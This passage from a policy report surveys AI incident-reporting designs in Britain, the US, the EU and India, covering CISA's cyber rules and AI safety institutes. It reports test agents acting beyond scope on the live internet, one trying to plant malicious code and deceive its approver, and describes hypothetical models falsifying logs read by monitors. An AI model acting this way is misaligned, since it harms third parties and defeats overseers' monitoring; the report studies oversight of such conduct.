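A second committee, which scrutinises the business department, dealt with incident reports more directly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in British AI safety. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute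 (which tests advanced models) to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training or suspend a service. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents.

In their proposals, the human rights committee is mostly concerned with unfair treatment by AI, and the business committee with powerful models that escape control. One regulator could handle both, but it would need equality lawyers for cases of unfair treatment and people who can read a model's activity logs for cases of lost control.

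Neither proposal is government policy. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without commitments. (Privacy International is a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry.)

### Two American designs

American researchers have worked out in more detail how a hub might work. They start from a similar position, since federal agencies have mostly handled AI within their own fields.

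#### Common rules for many receivers

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024), the source of CSET's proposal for an AI investigation board, recommends what it calls a federated framework. A central authority would set minimum requirements for what a report contains and how to classify it. Agencies and other organisations would then adapt these to their own fields. A medical agency, for example, could add questions about the patient but would have to keep the common ones.

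The framework would take three kinds of report. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could voluntarily report others that the law did not cover. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could also report, because people often encounter failures that regulators did not anticipate. Lee Dixon and Frase want all three because each kind misses some incidents. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare, for instance, produced few reports.

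Their best evidence also comes from healthcare. American states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, and the results are too inconsistent to combine easily into national trends. AI already has a similar problem. One volunteer database held 547 incidents by September 2023, and another, which uses different categories of harm, held more than 1,100 entries by July of that year. Shaffer Shane counted over 10,000 incidents since 2014, using news outlets. The periods differ a little, but most of the gap must come from what each collector counts.

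This argument supports common definitions more than it supports a common receiver. Fifty states could send comparable data to fifty offices if they all used the same form. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has since provided a candidate form with 29 criteria, which countries can use while keeping their own laws.

Lee Dixon and Frase say the body that receives reports should be independent of the company, but it could be a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. A professional association might get franker reports, though it could not order a recall.

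#### One voluntary hub

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, published a more centralised plan, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that Congress create a national hub for voluntary reports, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. Companies, researchers and the public could report hazards as well as incidents, so a laboratory could report a dangerous new capability before anyone had used it.

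Reporters could withhold their names from everyone except the hub's staff. Only companies that let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports, which would give developers an incentive to take part. Sharing reports would also warn competitors about flaws their systems have in common, and the American state laws do not provide for such warnings.

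Croxton and colleagues chose NIST because it already analyses reports of software vulnerabilities and works closely with industry. They compare its role to NASA's in aviation. They considered the federal cybersecurity agency but doubted that it could deal with discrimination or help with risks from chemical and biological weapons. The same doubt seems to apply to NIST, whose experience with incident reports is also mostly in software. NIST's vulnerability database fell badly behind in early 2024, a few months before they wrote, which suggests that even a well-regarded hub can receive more reports than it can handle.

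| | Lee Dixon and Frase's framework | The FAS hub |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Companies, for certain incidents | Nobody |
| Who receives | Agencies or other independent bodies, under common minimum rules | A single office, probably at NIST |
| Who analyses | The receivers, with an independent agency for significant incidents | The hub's staff |
| Who acts | Regulators and lawmakers; the investigation agency makes recommendations | Other federal agencies, if the hub shares the report |

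The hub's staff could follow up credible threats and alert the leaders of the commerce, homeland security and defence departments. They might also share reports with the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues want steps to limit retribution against companies that report voluntarily, but they do not propose a firm promise like the FAA's, so companies would have to trust that the steps worked. Even a neutral receiver may attract few companies, as the railways' scheme did.

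They estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. The estimate is loose because they base its upper end on a mandatory cyber reporting programme that received $73.9 million in 2024. Even the lower figure would roughly equal the budget of the federal AI institute, which Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts at about $10 million a year.

Congress has not adopted either design. In September 2024 a House committee approved a bill that provided only for a report on how to set up an incident database, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025). The bill did not become law before that Congress ended. According to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*, Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted a bill in 2026 that would require developers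 to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to alert Congress to the worst of these. The draft specified no penalties.

### One agency or many

A central agency could notice when incidents in different industries involve the same AI model. Suppose a speech-to-text model invents a sentence whenever a speaker pauses for several seconds, and a doctor's note-taking software, a bank's complaints line and a police interview system all use it. The health regulator hears that a patient's notes list a drug she never took. The financial regulator hears that a bank recorded a complaint wrongly, and a police watchdog hears that a suspect disputes his statement. Each could treat its case as an isolated transcription error because it hasn't seen the other two reports.

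Such an agency could also make better use of scarce experts. Few people can work out from a model's logs why it behaved as it did, and 13 British regulators would have to compete with one another and with AI companies to hire them. The agency would also be able to take reports of incidents like the Belgian man's death, because its mandate would not be limited to one industry.

The usual objection is that a central agency would be too far from the places where AI is used. In *AI & Human Rights*, written for the law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn that one regulator for every sector is ambitious and could lack specialist knowledge of how each industry uses AI. In the transcription example, an engineer at the agency would spot the common fault, but a police specialist would be quicker to see that an invented "yes" in an interview could send someone to prison, and would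 know which old cases to reopen.

Companies worry more about reporting twice. A bank would have to report a serious failure to both its financial regulator and the new agency, perhaps by different deadlines. Deadlines already differ in American cybersecurity. Lee Dixon and Frase note that banks have 36 hours to notify their regulator of a cyber incident, while credit unions, which do much the same work, have 72.

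Requiring the first regulator to forward each AI report to the hub would solve much of this. The company would report once, the specialist regulator would still see the report first, and the hub would have the information it needs to find patterns. The form would have to record which model the product used, and the regulators would have to recognise AI failures, but neither requires a regulator for all of AI.

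Forwarding cannot help with incidents that no existing regulator covers. The hub would have to receive those reports itself, and its lack of powers matters most in these cases. A hub that learned of a dangerous companion chatbot could write to Ofcom, which might answer that the chatbot was outside its mandate. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes one possible remedy, a central body with strong legal authority that would convene the existing regulators and check that they had the resources for AI. A full AI regulator would have even more power, but it could not start handling reports until Parliament had passed a law and the regulator had found staff.

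In the meantime, the coroners' rule would be easy to add to a hub. Every body that received a warning from the hub would have to reply within 56 days, saying what it would do or why it would do nothing. Ministers could then at least see from a refusal where the gap was. The rule is weak because coroners cannot punish a body that fails to reply, and 56 days is far too long to wait when an agent is still breaking into other people's systems.

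## Cybersecurity agencies as the hub

The British plan to bring AI incidents into a cybersecurity bill is appealing because cybersecurity agencies already run something like the hub that reformers want for AI. They take reports from many industries, warn other companies about what they learn, and have staff on duty at night. California also hosts its AI portal on its cyber centre's web page. The American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the most useful agency to study, because Congress has passed a detailed incident-reporting law for it. But that law covers computer break-ins and disruptions, and many AI failures involve neither.

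### What companies must tell CISA

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends federal civilian networks and helps companies that run power grids, hospitals and other essential services defend theirs. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), the Act's text in the U.S. Code, requires a covered company to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. If the company pays a ransom to attackers who have locked its systems, it must report the payment within 24 hours.

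The company must also preserve relevant data and send updates until it tells CISA that the incident is over. CISA cannot shorten the 72-hour deadline. This gives companies time to respond to an attack before reporting it, but CISA might not learn of an emergency for three days.

The Act applies to 16 "critical infrastructure" sectors, including energy, finance, healthcare and information technology. It leaves CISA to decide which companies in those sectors must report. CISA's proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The rule would exempt most small businesses, though some hospitals, communications providers and defence contractors would have to report whatever their size. A large AI developer would probably count as an information technology company.

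The company must report what it knows about the affected systems, the weaknesses the intruder exploited, the defences in place, the kinds of information taken and the culprit's identity. An investigator could do much more with this than with the four items in a Californian AI incident report. But the Act does not mention an AI model's instructions or permissions, so the report would not include them.

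#### Protection for companies that report

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability. CIRCIA is designed to do both by treating companies differently depending on whether they report.

Federal, state and local governments may not use information obtained solely from a company's report to CISA to regulate or penalise that company, unless the regulator accepts the CISA report in place of one of its own. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request, and nobody can sue the company for submitting it. These protections do not cover the company's ordinary records, such as logs, which a court can still order it to produce. Regulators can also act on information they get from other sources.

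If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it can ask the company for information. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce information, and the US Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. CISA may give the subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the company. The Act sets no fine for a late report, so the main penalty for not reporting is losing the protection. None of the three state AI laws offers developers a similar bargain.

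CIRCIA also has stronger rules on sharing information than those laws, which leave sharing largely to the receiver's discretion. CISA must share each report with the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. It must check at once whether the report concerns a continuing threat and, if so, send anonymised warnings to others who may be at risk, including private companies. Other federal agencies that receive cyber incident reports must send them to CISA within 24 hours.

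#### The rule is still under review

Most of the reporting system does not yet operate, because the compulsory duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, then missed both the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and its own target of May 2026. In June it held four days of public meetings with more than 1,200 participants, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). Fein, Skeath and Leslie thought the meetings offered clues to how CISA might change the proposal (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

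CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, almost five years after Congress passed the Act. Until then, federal civilian agencies must report to CISA under other rules, and private companies report voluntarily.

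### Four AI failures under the Act's definition

CIRCIA defines a cyber incident as an event that jeopardises an information system, or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it, "without lawful authority". For example, someone might read or alter files without permission, or stop their owner from using them. CIRCIA covers only actual harm to the system or the information, so a near miss is not reportable. Federal law's general definition of an incident also includes imminent threats, as PolicyRisk explains in its guide to the wording.

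A company has to report an incident only if it is also substantial, such as one that causes a serious loss of confidential data or disrupts the company's business. The results for four AI failures are quite different.

| AI failure | Is it a cyber incident? | Who would have to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders steal a model's weights | Yes | The developer |
| A company's agent breaks into a supplier's servers | Yes, for the supplier | The supplier, if the breach is substantial |
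| A hiring tool marks down older applicants | No, unless somebody tampered with it | Nobody |
| A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself | No, unless somebody tampered with it | Nobody |

The stolen weights are the easy case because the developer has lost control of confidential information. CISA could expect a report within 72 hours and would not have to wait until somebody is hurt, as California does. CISA's staff could then help work out how the thieves got in and warn other developers about the method.

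The case of the agent that logs in to a supplier's servers while testing its own company's network is harder. CIRCIA excludes break-ins carried out in good faith at the system owner's request, which covers ordinary security tests. But the supplier didn't request this one, so for the supplier it is a cyber incident, whether or not anyone intended it.

But the duty to report falls on the company that "experiences" the incident. The supplier has to report, while the company that ran the agent and holds its logs probably does not, because its own systems are unharmed. CISA could not easily compel that company to explain either, because the subpoena power covers companies that have suffered an incident and failed to report it. The supplier's report might name the company that ran the agent. CISA could then pass the name to investigators, because the Act lets investigators use reports to pursue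 crimes that arise from an incident.

CISA's final rule could make this worse. CISA's proposed rule (2024) summarised earlier comments from industry. The internet company Cloudflare and several banking associations had asked it to cover only incidents caused by malicious intent. Many others wanted a high threshold for reporting, partly so that CISA would not receive more reports than it could handle. If the final rule required malice, the supplier could argue that a misguided agent had none, and CISA might not receive a report from either company.

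The hiring tool does not meet the definition because the employer bought it, installed it and let it score the applicants, so nothing happened without lawful authority. It may well break discrimination law, but enforcing that law in workplaces is the job of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency. The chatbot is similar, because it can seriously harm its user while the developer's computers work as designed and every file stays private.

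Volunteering a report would not solve the problem. CIRCIA protects companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents, but a developer that told CISA about the chatbot would not be reporting a cyber incident, so it could not count on that protection. CISA's duty to share reports within 24 hours would not clearly apply either. An official might send the report to a consumer protection agency, but CIRCIA would not require it.

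### CISA's own work on AI

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents and weaknesses. It wrote the playbook with AI companies and other governments after two practice exercises in 2024. The playbook, which is voluntary, explains what a company should tell CISA about an incident and what CISA will do with the information. A developer could use it to report stolen model weights or tampering with training data, but it doesn't address problems such as unfair hiring decisions.

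CISA now has fewer people to do this work. Its staff fell by about a third during 2025, from roughly 3,400 to about 2,400. The administration also asked Congress to cut its budget of just under $3 billion a year by nearly $500 million for 2026. CISA is still far larger than New York's DIGIT or the two-person AI operation proposed for Cal OES. But CIRCIA will give it several hundred thousand potential reporters, and their reports will mostly concern ordinary cyberattacks, so AI reports would have to compete with those for staff attention.

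CISA can improve what it collects without waiting for the final rule. On 9 November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form for incident reports, according to MeriTalk. The form records whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or somebody tricking staff. It also uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which helps CISA's staff spot links between apparently unrelated attacks. For AI incidents, an equivalent form would record which model and version the company was using and what permissions the model had.

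### The cost of too many receivers

American cybersecurity also shows the problem with letting each agency write its own reporting rule. A report that DHS delivered in September 2023 counted 45 requirements at 22 federal agencies. Seven more were on the way, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023). Robert Silvers, the official who led the work, called the rules "too much of a patchwork", according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023).

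DHS wrote the report for a 33-agency council that Congress had created to address the problem. Its recommendations included a single web portal and a model form that every agency could adopt, according to TechTarget (2023). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, judged that the proposals could help if agencies carried them out effectively.

Companies still face separate duties three years later. A defence contractor with a security clearance has 72 hours to report a cyber incident to the defence department. A listed company has four days to tell investors about a serious incident through the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, both duties are expected to continue alongside CIRCIA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that CIRCIA would cover 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors, which already report to the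 defence department.

To reduce duplicate reporting, CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. The exemption applies only once CISA and that agency have agreed on how to share the reports, so CISA needs a separate agreement with each agency. Until that agreement is signed, the company must report to both.

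The European Commission proposed a more direct solution in November 2025. A company would submit one report through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would send it to every authority entitled to it. The authorities would keep their powers, and ENISA would mainly run the system that connects them. The proposal covers cybersecurity, personal data, financial firms, digital identity services and critical infrastructure, but not serious incidents under the AI Act. The EU's July 2026 changes to that Act kept the reporting of those incidents separate.

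As proposed, the entry point would help a hospital that had to report a cyberattack under several laws. But if the hospital's triage software underestimated heart problems in women, the software's maker would have to find the right authority itself. Adding AI incidents would be fairly simple in principle, because ENISA would not need to understand a report to deliver it, though the form would need enough questions about the product and the harm to identify the right recipients.

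### India looks beyond its cyber agency

India's national Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) already receives cyber incident reports. Its 2022 directions require organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them, a much shorter deadline than CISA's. These include attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. CERT-In, like CISA, should therefore receive reports of stolen models, but organisations have no obvious reason to send it reports of biased ones.

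In January 2025, a report by the Indian government's advisers proposed a separate database of problems that AI had caused in practice, to be run by a technical secretariat, a new central office for AI policy. The government's guidelines that November kept the idea of a national database. The database would help officials learn which risks were real, but it would not in itself let them order companies to fix problems.

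In *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, Raju and Ravindran (2025) of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras work out in detail how such a database might operate. They think CERT-In's rules are insufficient because AI can cause harm that conventional cyber threats would not. They argue that ordinary procedures for computer incidents assume a system has either failed or not, and leave the repair to technical staff. But an AI system can keep running while its answers slowly get worse or it treats one group unfairly, and judging the damage may take a doctor or a lawyer as well as an engineer.

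They propose an ombudsman, an independent official body that would receive AI incident reports and oversee a "federated" database. Regions and industries would keep their own records, which the national body could search. A report would pass through several hands:

1. Someone reports an incident through a website or a messaging service such as WhatsApp, in a regional language if they prefer.
2. An analyst checks the evidence and ranks the incident by its severity and effects.
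3. The ombudsman's staff publish an anonymised account and notify the company responsible and the regulator for its industry.
4. The company tells both of them what it has done about the problem.
5. The regulator can impose a fine or have the system shut down, if the incident is serious enough.

This arrangement could reach people who would never think of contacting a cybersecurity agency. Raju and Ravindran give the example of elderly people in rural areas who must pass a facial recognition check to collect their pensions. If the software stops recognising a pensioner, she needs a free telephone line and perhaps a local helper, rather than a form about malware.

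The plan is less developed in the parts that would bind companies. It leaves the deadlines for their replies as variables, "M" days and "M+K" days, because the length would depend on the incident and nobody has yet settled the rules. Makers and operators of high-risk systems would have to report, but India had no official classification of which systems were high-risk. The ombudsman's staff would also need a company's cooperation to check whether a chatbot had really given a dangerous answer, because they would have no direct access to the model's logs.

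The ombudsman's independence is also in some doubt, because the paper would place the incident board under the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that funds and promotes AI in the country. The experts Raju and Ravindran consulted advised starting with a body that only collects incidents at first and takes on monitoring and regulation later. CERT-In would presumably keep receiving reports of cyber incidents in the meantime, so a company whose AI system leaked personal data could have to tell CERT-In, the data protection board and the ombudsman.

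### When there is no attacker

A new AI agency would find it hard to quickly match CISA's portal, round-the-clock staff and legal protection for people who report incidents. A cyber agency is probably the best available body to receive the first reports of stolen model weights and of AI agents that break into other people's systems, provided someone who understands models joins the investigation.

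The danger is that a cybersecurity agency's staff would set aside AI incidents that don't involve an attack. An analyst who receives a report of a strange AI failure will naturally look for an intruder. If there is none, the analyst has good reason to close the case and move on to a ransomware attack.

The person reporting an AI incident often cannot know whether an intruder caused it. Suppose a company's hiring software suddenly starts rejecting almost everyone over 50. A developer might have trained it badly, or an attacker might have corrupted its training data. The rejections would look the same in either case. Only the attack is a cyber incident under CIRCIA, and telling the two apart could take weeks. An agency that accepts reports only once the cause is known will miss some attacks as well as ordinary failures.

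A cybersecurity agency can define its subject more broadly. Raju and Ravindran describe guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee that grades incidents in generative AI services partly by the social harm they cause. Congress could likewise require a company to tell CISA when its own AI agent acts without authority on someone else's system, so that the party holding the logs would have to report. It could also require CISA to forward any AI report it turns away to another body, such as the employment commission or a consumer agency, and to tell the sender where it went. Forwarding would take some staff time, but much less than investigating bias or self-harm.

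CIRCIA's protections would be harder to extend. Congress designed them for companies that criminals had attacked, and it makes sense not to punish a hospital for admitting that somebody broke into its network. But the developer of a chatbot that encouraged a user to harm himself may itself be at fault. If the protections covered its report to CISA, regulators could be barred from using what it disclosed, and the user's family might be unable to use in court the most candid account of what went wrong.

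## AI safety institutes

A cybersecurity agency can trace how an AI agent got into a network but may need help working out why. In Britain and the United States, many of the officials who could provide that help work at an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Several proposals would send incident reports to these institutes or the ministries that oversee them. So far, no law in either country requires companies to report incidents to its institute.

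### How the two institutes are set up

The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American institute is part of NIST, the standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change followed President Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA.

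| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision, no Act of Parliament | Departmental decision, no Act of Congress |
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, until ministers reorganised departments in 2026 | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million to $15 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A much smaller office, with no permanent director since July 2026 |
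| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, including with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Voluntary, with the same three, Microsoft and xAI |
| Duty on companies to report incidents to it | None | None |

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the lower American budget figure, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The higher figure comes from IFP, a think tank. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that more money alone might not give the centre the authority to do its job, because its responsibilities are not written into law.

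The agreements mainly cover testing. The US centre signed those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). On 2 June the President told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

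NIST's official description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls it industry's primary point of contact in the federal government. The centre's listed tasks include evaluating models and helping companies develop voluntary standards, but not receiving incident reports. A developer might well report an incident to people it already knows there, but it isn't required to.

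### Reading a report and checking it

In the earlier case of the model that falsified the logs its monitors read, California's emergency office would have only the developer's account, but an institute can test the model. If its staff examined the same version before release, they can check their old results for signs of the behaviour. They can also set up a similar task to see whether the model falsifies its logs again, then give the task to other companies' models. If those models do the same, the other developers need a warning.

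Staff who test agents are also used to reading long records of what an agent did. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result can hide a serious mistake. An agent may book the right flight but do something harmful along the way. A body receiving incident reports would have the same difficulty if it got a one-paragraph account of the outcome, or if it got the full record but had nobody who could read it.

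Testing a model before release only partly prepares an institute to investigate an incident. The institute may have tested the model outside the product where the incident happened, with different instructions, tools and permissions. To reproduce the failure, staff need the version that failed and the logs from that day, which the company holds. An institute that found nothing alarming before release may also be slow to accept that its tests missed something.

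The institutes also do not study every kind of harm. According to NIST's description, the US centre is meant to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. When British ministers renamed their institute, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Either body could analyse a report of stolen model weights or of an agent that broke into a supplier's servers. Their staff could probably also test a hiring tool that marks down older applicants, but they have been told to work on other risks.

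### An incident at the British institute

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains the cause. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks on which AI agents try to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations on the live internet.

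Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the total of 19 makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so its figures are weak evidence of how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

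In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it wrote that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then the agents had been active since 25 July, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. AISI has promised to monitor tests as they run and to allow internet access only when staff can justify it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, responded that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

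Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, about the incident and worked with it to notify the users the agents had approached. It also contacted other affected parties and is continuing the investigation with Anthropic and OpenAI. It plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The account does not mention notifying a regulator.

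AISI therefore judged for itself how serious the incident was, whom to warn and how much to publish. It appears to have done this well, disclosing the incident within weeks and criticising its own precautions. But it had an interest in the answers. AISI reported that a badly written task sometimes led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI is not a neutral judge of how much blame belongs to its test and how much to the model, and that question matters a good deal to Anthropic.

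The same difficulty would arise if a company reported a similar accident to AISI. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models exploited a real website during a test run with the security firm Irregular, after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. AISI's staff would know what to ask about such a case, but they might find it harder to call the precautions careless because they have described their own set-up as common practice.

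An institute that receives incident reports should probably report its own incidents to a different body. The National Cyber Security Centre could take reports of attacks on computers. Shaffer Shane's proposal that the British government begin by reporting incidents in its own use of AI would have covered this incident too, provided the reports did not go to AISI. The METR review may fill some of the gap, but AISI is helping to decide how much METR will examine.

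### What an institute cannot do

Neither institute can demand a company's logs, order a repair or impose a fine. If a developer sends a vague report and ignores follow-up questions, the institute can do little except remind the developer that they will need to work together again. A developer that resents being pressed can also give the institute less access to its next model. The British tests depended on developers' goodwill, since the developers had allowed AISI to run their models without the usual filters.

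Ministers can also change what an institute does without the legislature's approval. When the US institute became CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to the Commerce Department. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, again without needing Congress's approval.

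The US centre has been especially unsettled in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The centre stopped publishing its safety assessments, which is a serious fault in a body that might have to warn others. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

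In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the President.

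Because AISI has no statute, a British minister could ask it to start taking voluntary incident reports within a week, whereas a new regulator would have to wait for Parliament. But the next minister could cancel the arrangement just as quickly, so companies would have little reason to build their procedures around it. Both institutes also answer to ministries responsible for economic growth.

### Bills that would send reports to NIST or its department

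The first serious attempt in Congress was the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act of 2024. It would have had NIST add weaknesses in AI systems to the National Vulnerability Database, its public catalogue of software flaws. The database works better for faults that someone can describe once and repair, such as a bug that exposes users' files, than for incidents. An incident record needs to cover what the system was doing, who was hurt and what happened next. For incidents, the bill provided only for further study, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

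In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked NIST, including the centre, to help bring AI into the standards and procedures that incident response teams use. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA did part of this in October 2026, when they published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The practices can improve how a company responds to an incident, but they do not require it to report one.

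The 2026 proposals go further, in different ways. Representative Moran's draft would require developers to report to the Commerce Department. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a measure introduced on 25 June that is probably this draft. If it became law, the department would presumably ask the centre to interpret the reports.

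Two other bills could strengthen the centre's legal status. The Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would establish it by statute but leave most of its work voluntary, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to make the centre an agency of the department and what extra authority it might need. Because the study is optional, the centre could gain a legal basis without gaining new powers.

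The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for the most powerful models but would give the testing to the National Security Agency.

None of these bills has become law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one with an incident-reporting duty, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September. Any bill still pending in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models with some Republican support, although a Republican president could still veto them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report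 in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

The White House has begun to set up its own reporting channel. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The centre was not given this role, even though it already had agreements with the main developers.

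### Letting the institute analyse and another body enforce

When an institute lacks powers, the usual proposal is to pair it with a body that has them. The British business committee wants AISI to supply technical evidence and a separate regulator to act on it. AISI's engineers could then leave enforcement to the regulator, which would need to recruit fewer engineers in competition with AI companies.

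An institute that cannot compel disclosure has to rely on a regulator when a developer withholds evidence. Suppose a developer reports to the institute on Monday that its model has been falsifying its logs. By Thursday, the institute's engineers have reproduced the behaviour and believe that the model would also deceive customers' monitoring systems. They need the original logs to find out how long this has been going on, but the developer declines to hand them over. The institute must then ask the regulator to demand them. The EU's version of this procedure gives the AI Office 30 days to answer a national authority, which is a long time if customers are still using the model.

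Suppose the regulator gets the logs and orders the developer to withdraw the model. The developer brings in its own experts, who say the institute's test was unrealistic. A regulator with no engineers cannot tell who is right. It can rely on the institute, but then the institute in effect makes the decision, and its staff will have to defend it in court. The regulator therefore needs at least a few technical people of its own, so the saving is smaller than it first appears.

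Someone must decide which findings the institute has to pass on to the body that enforces the rules. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, based on reporting by Politico, outlines a bill that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress, which also separates analysis from enforcement. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would examine the companies and their models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could order a suspension.

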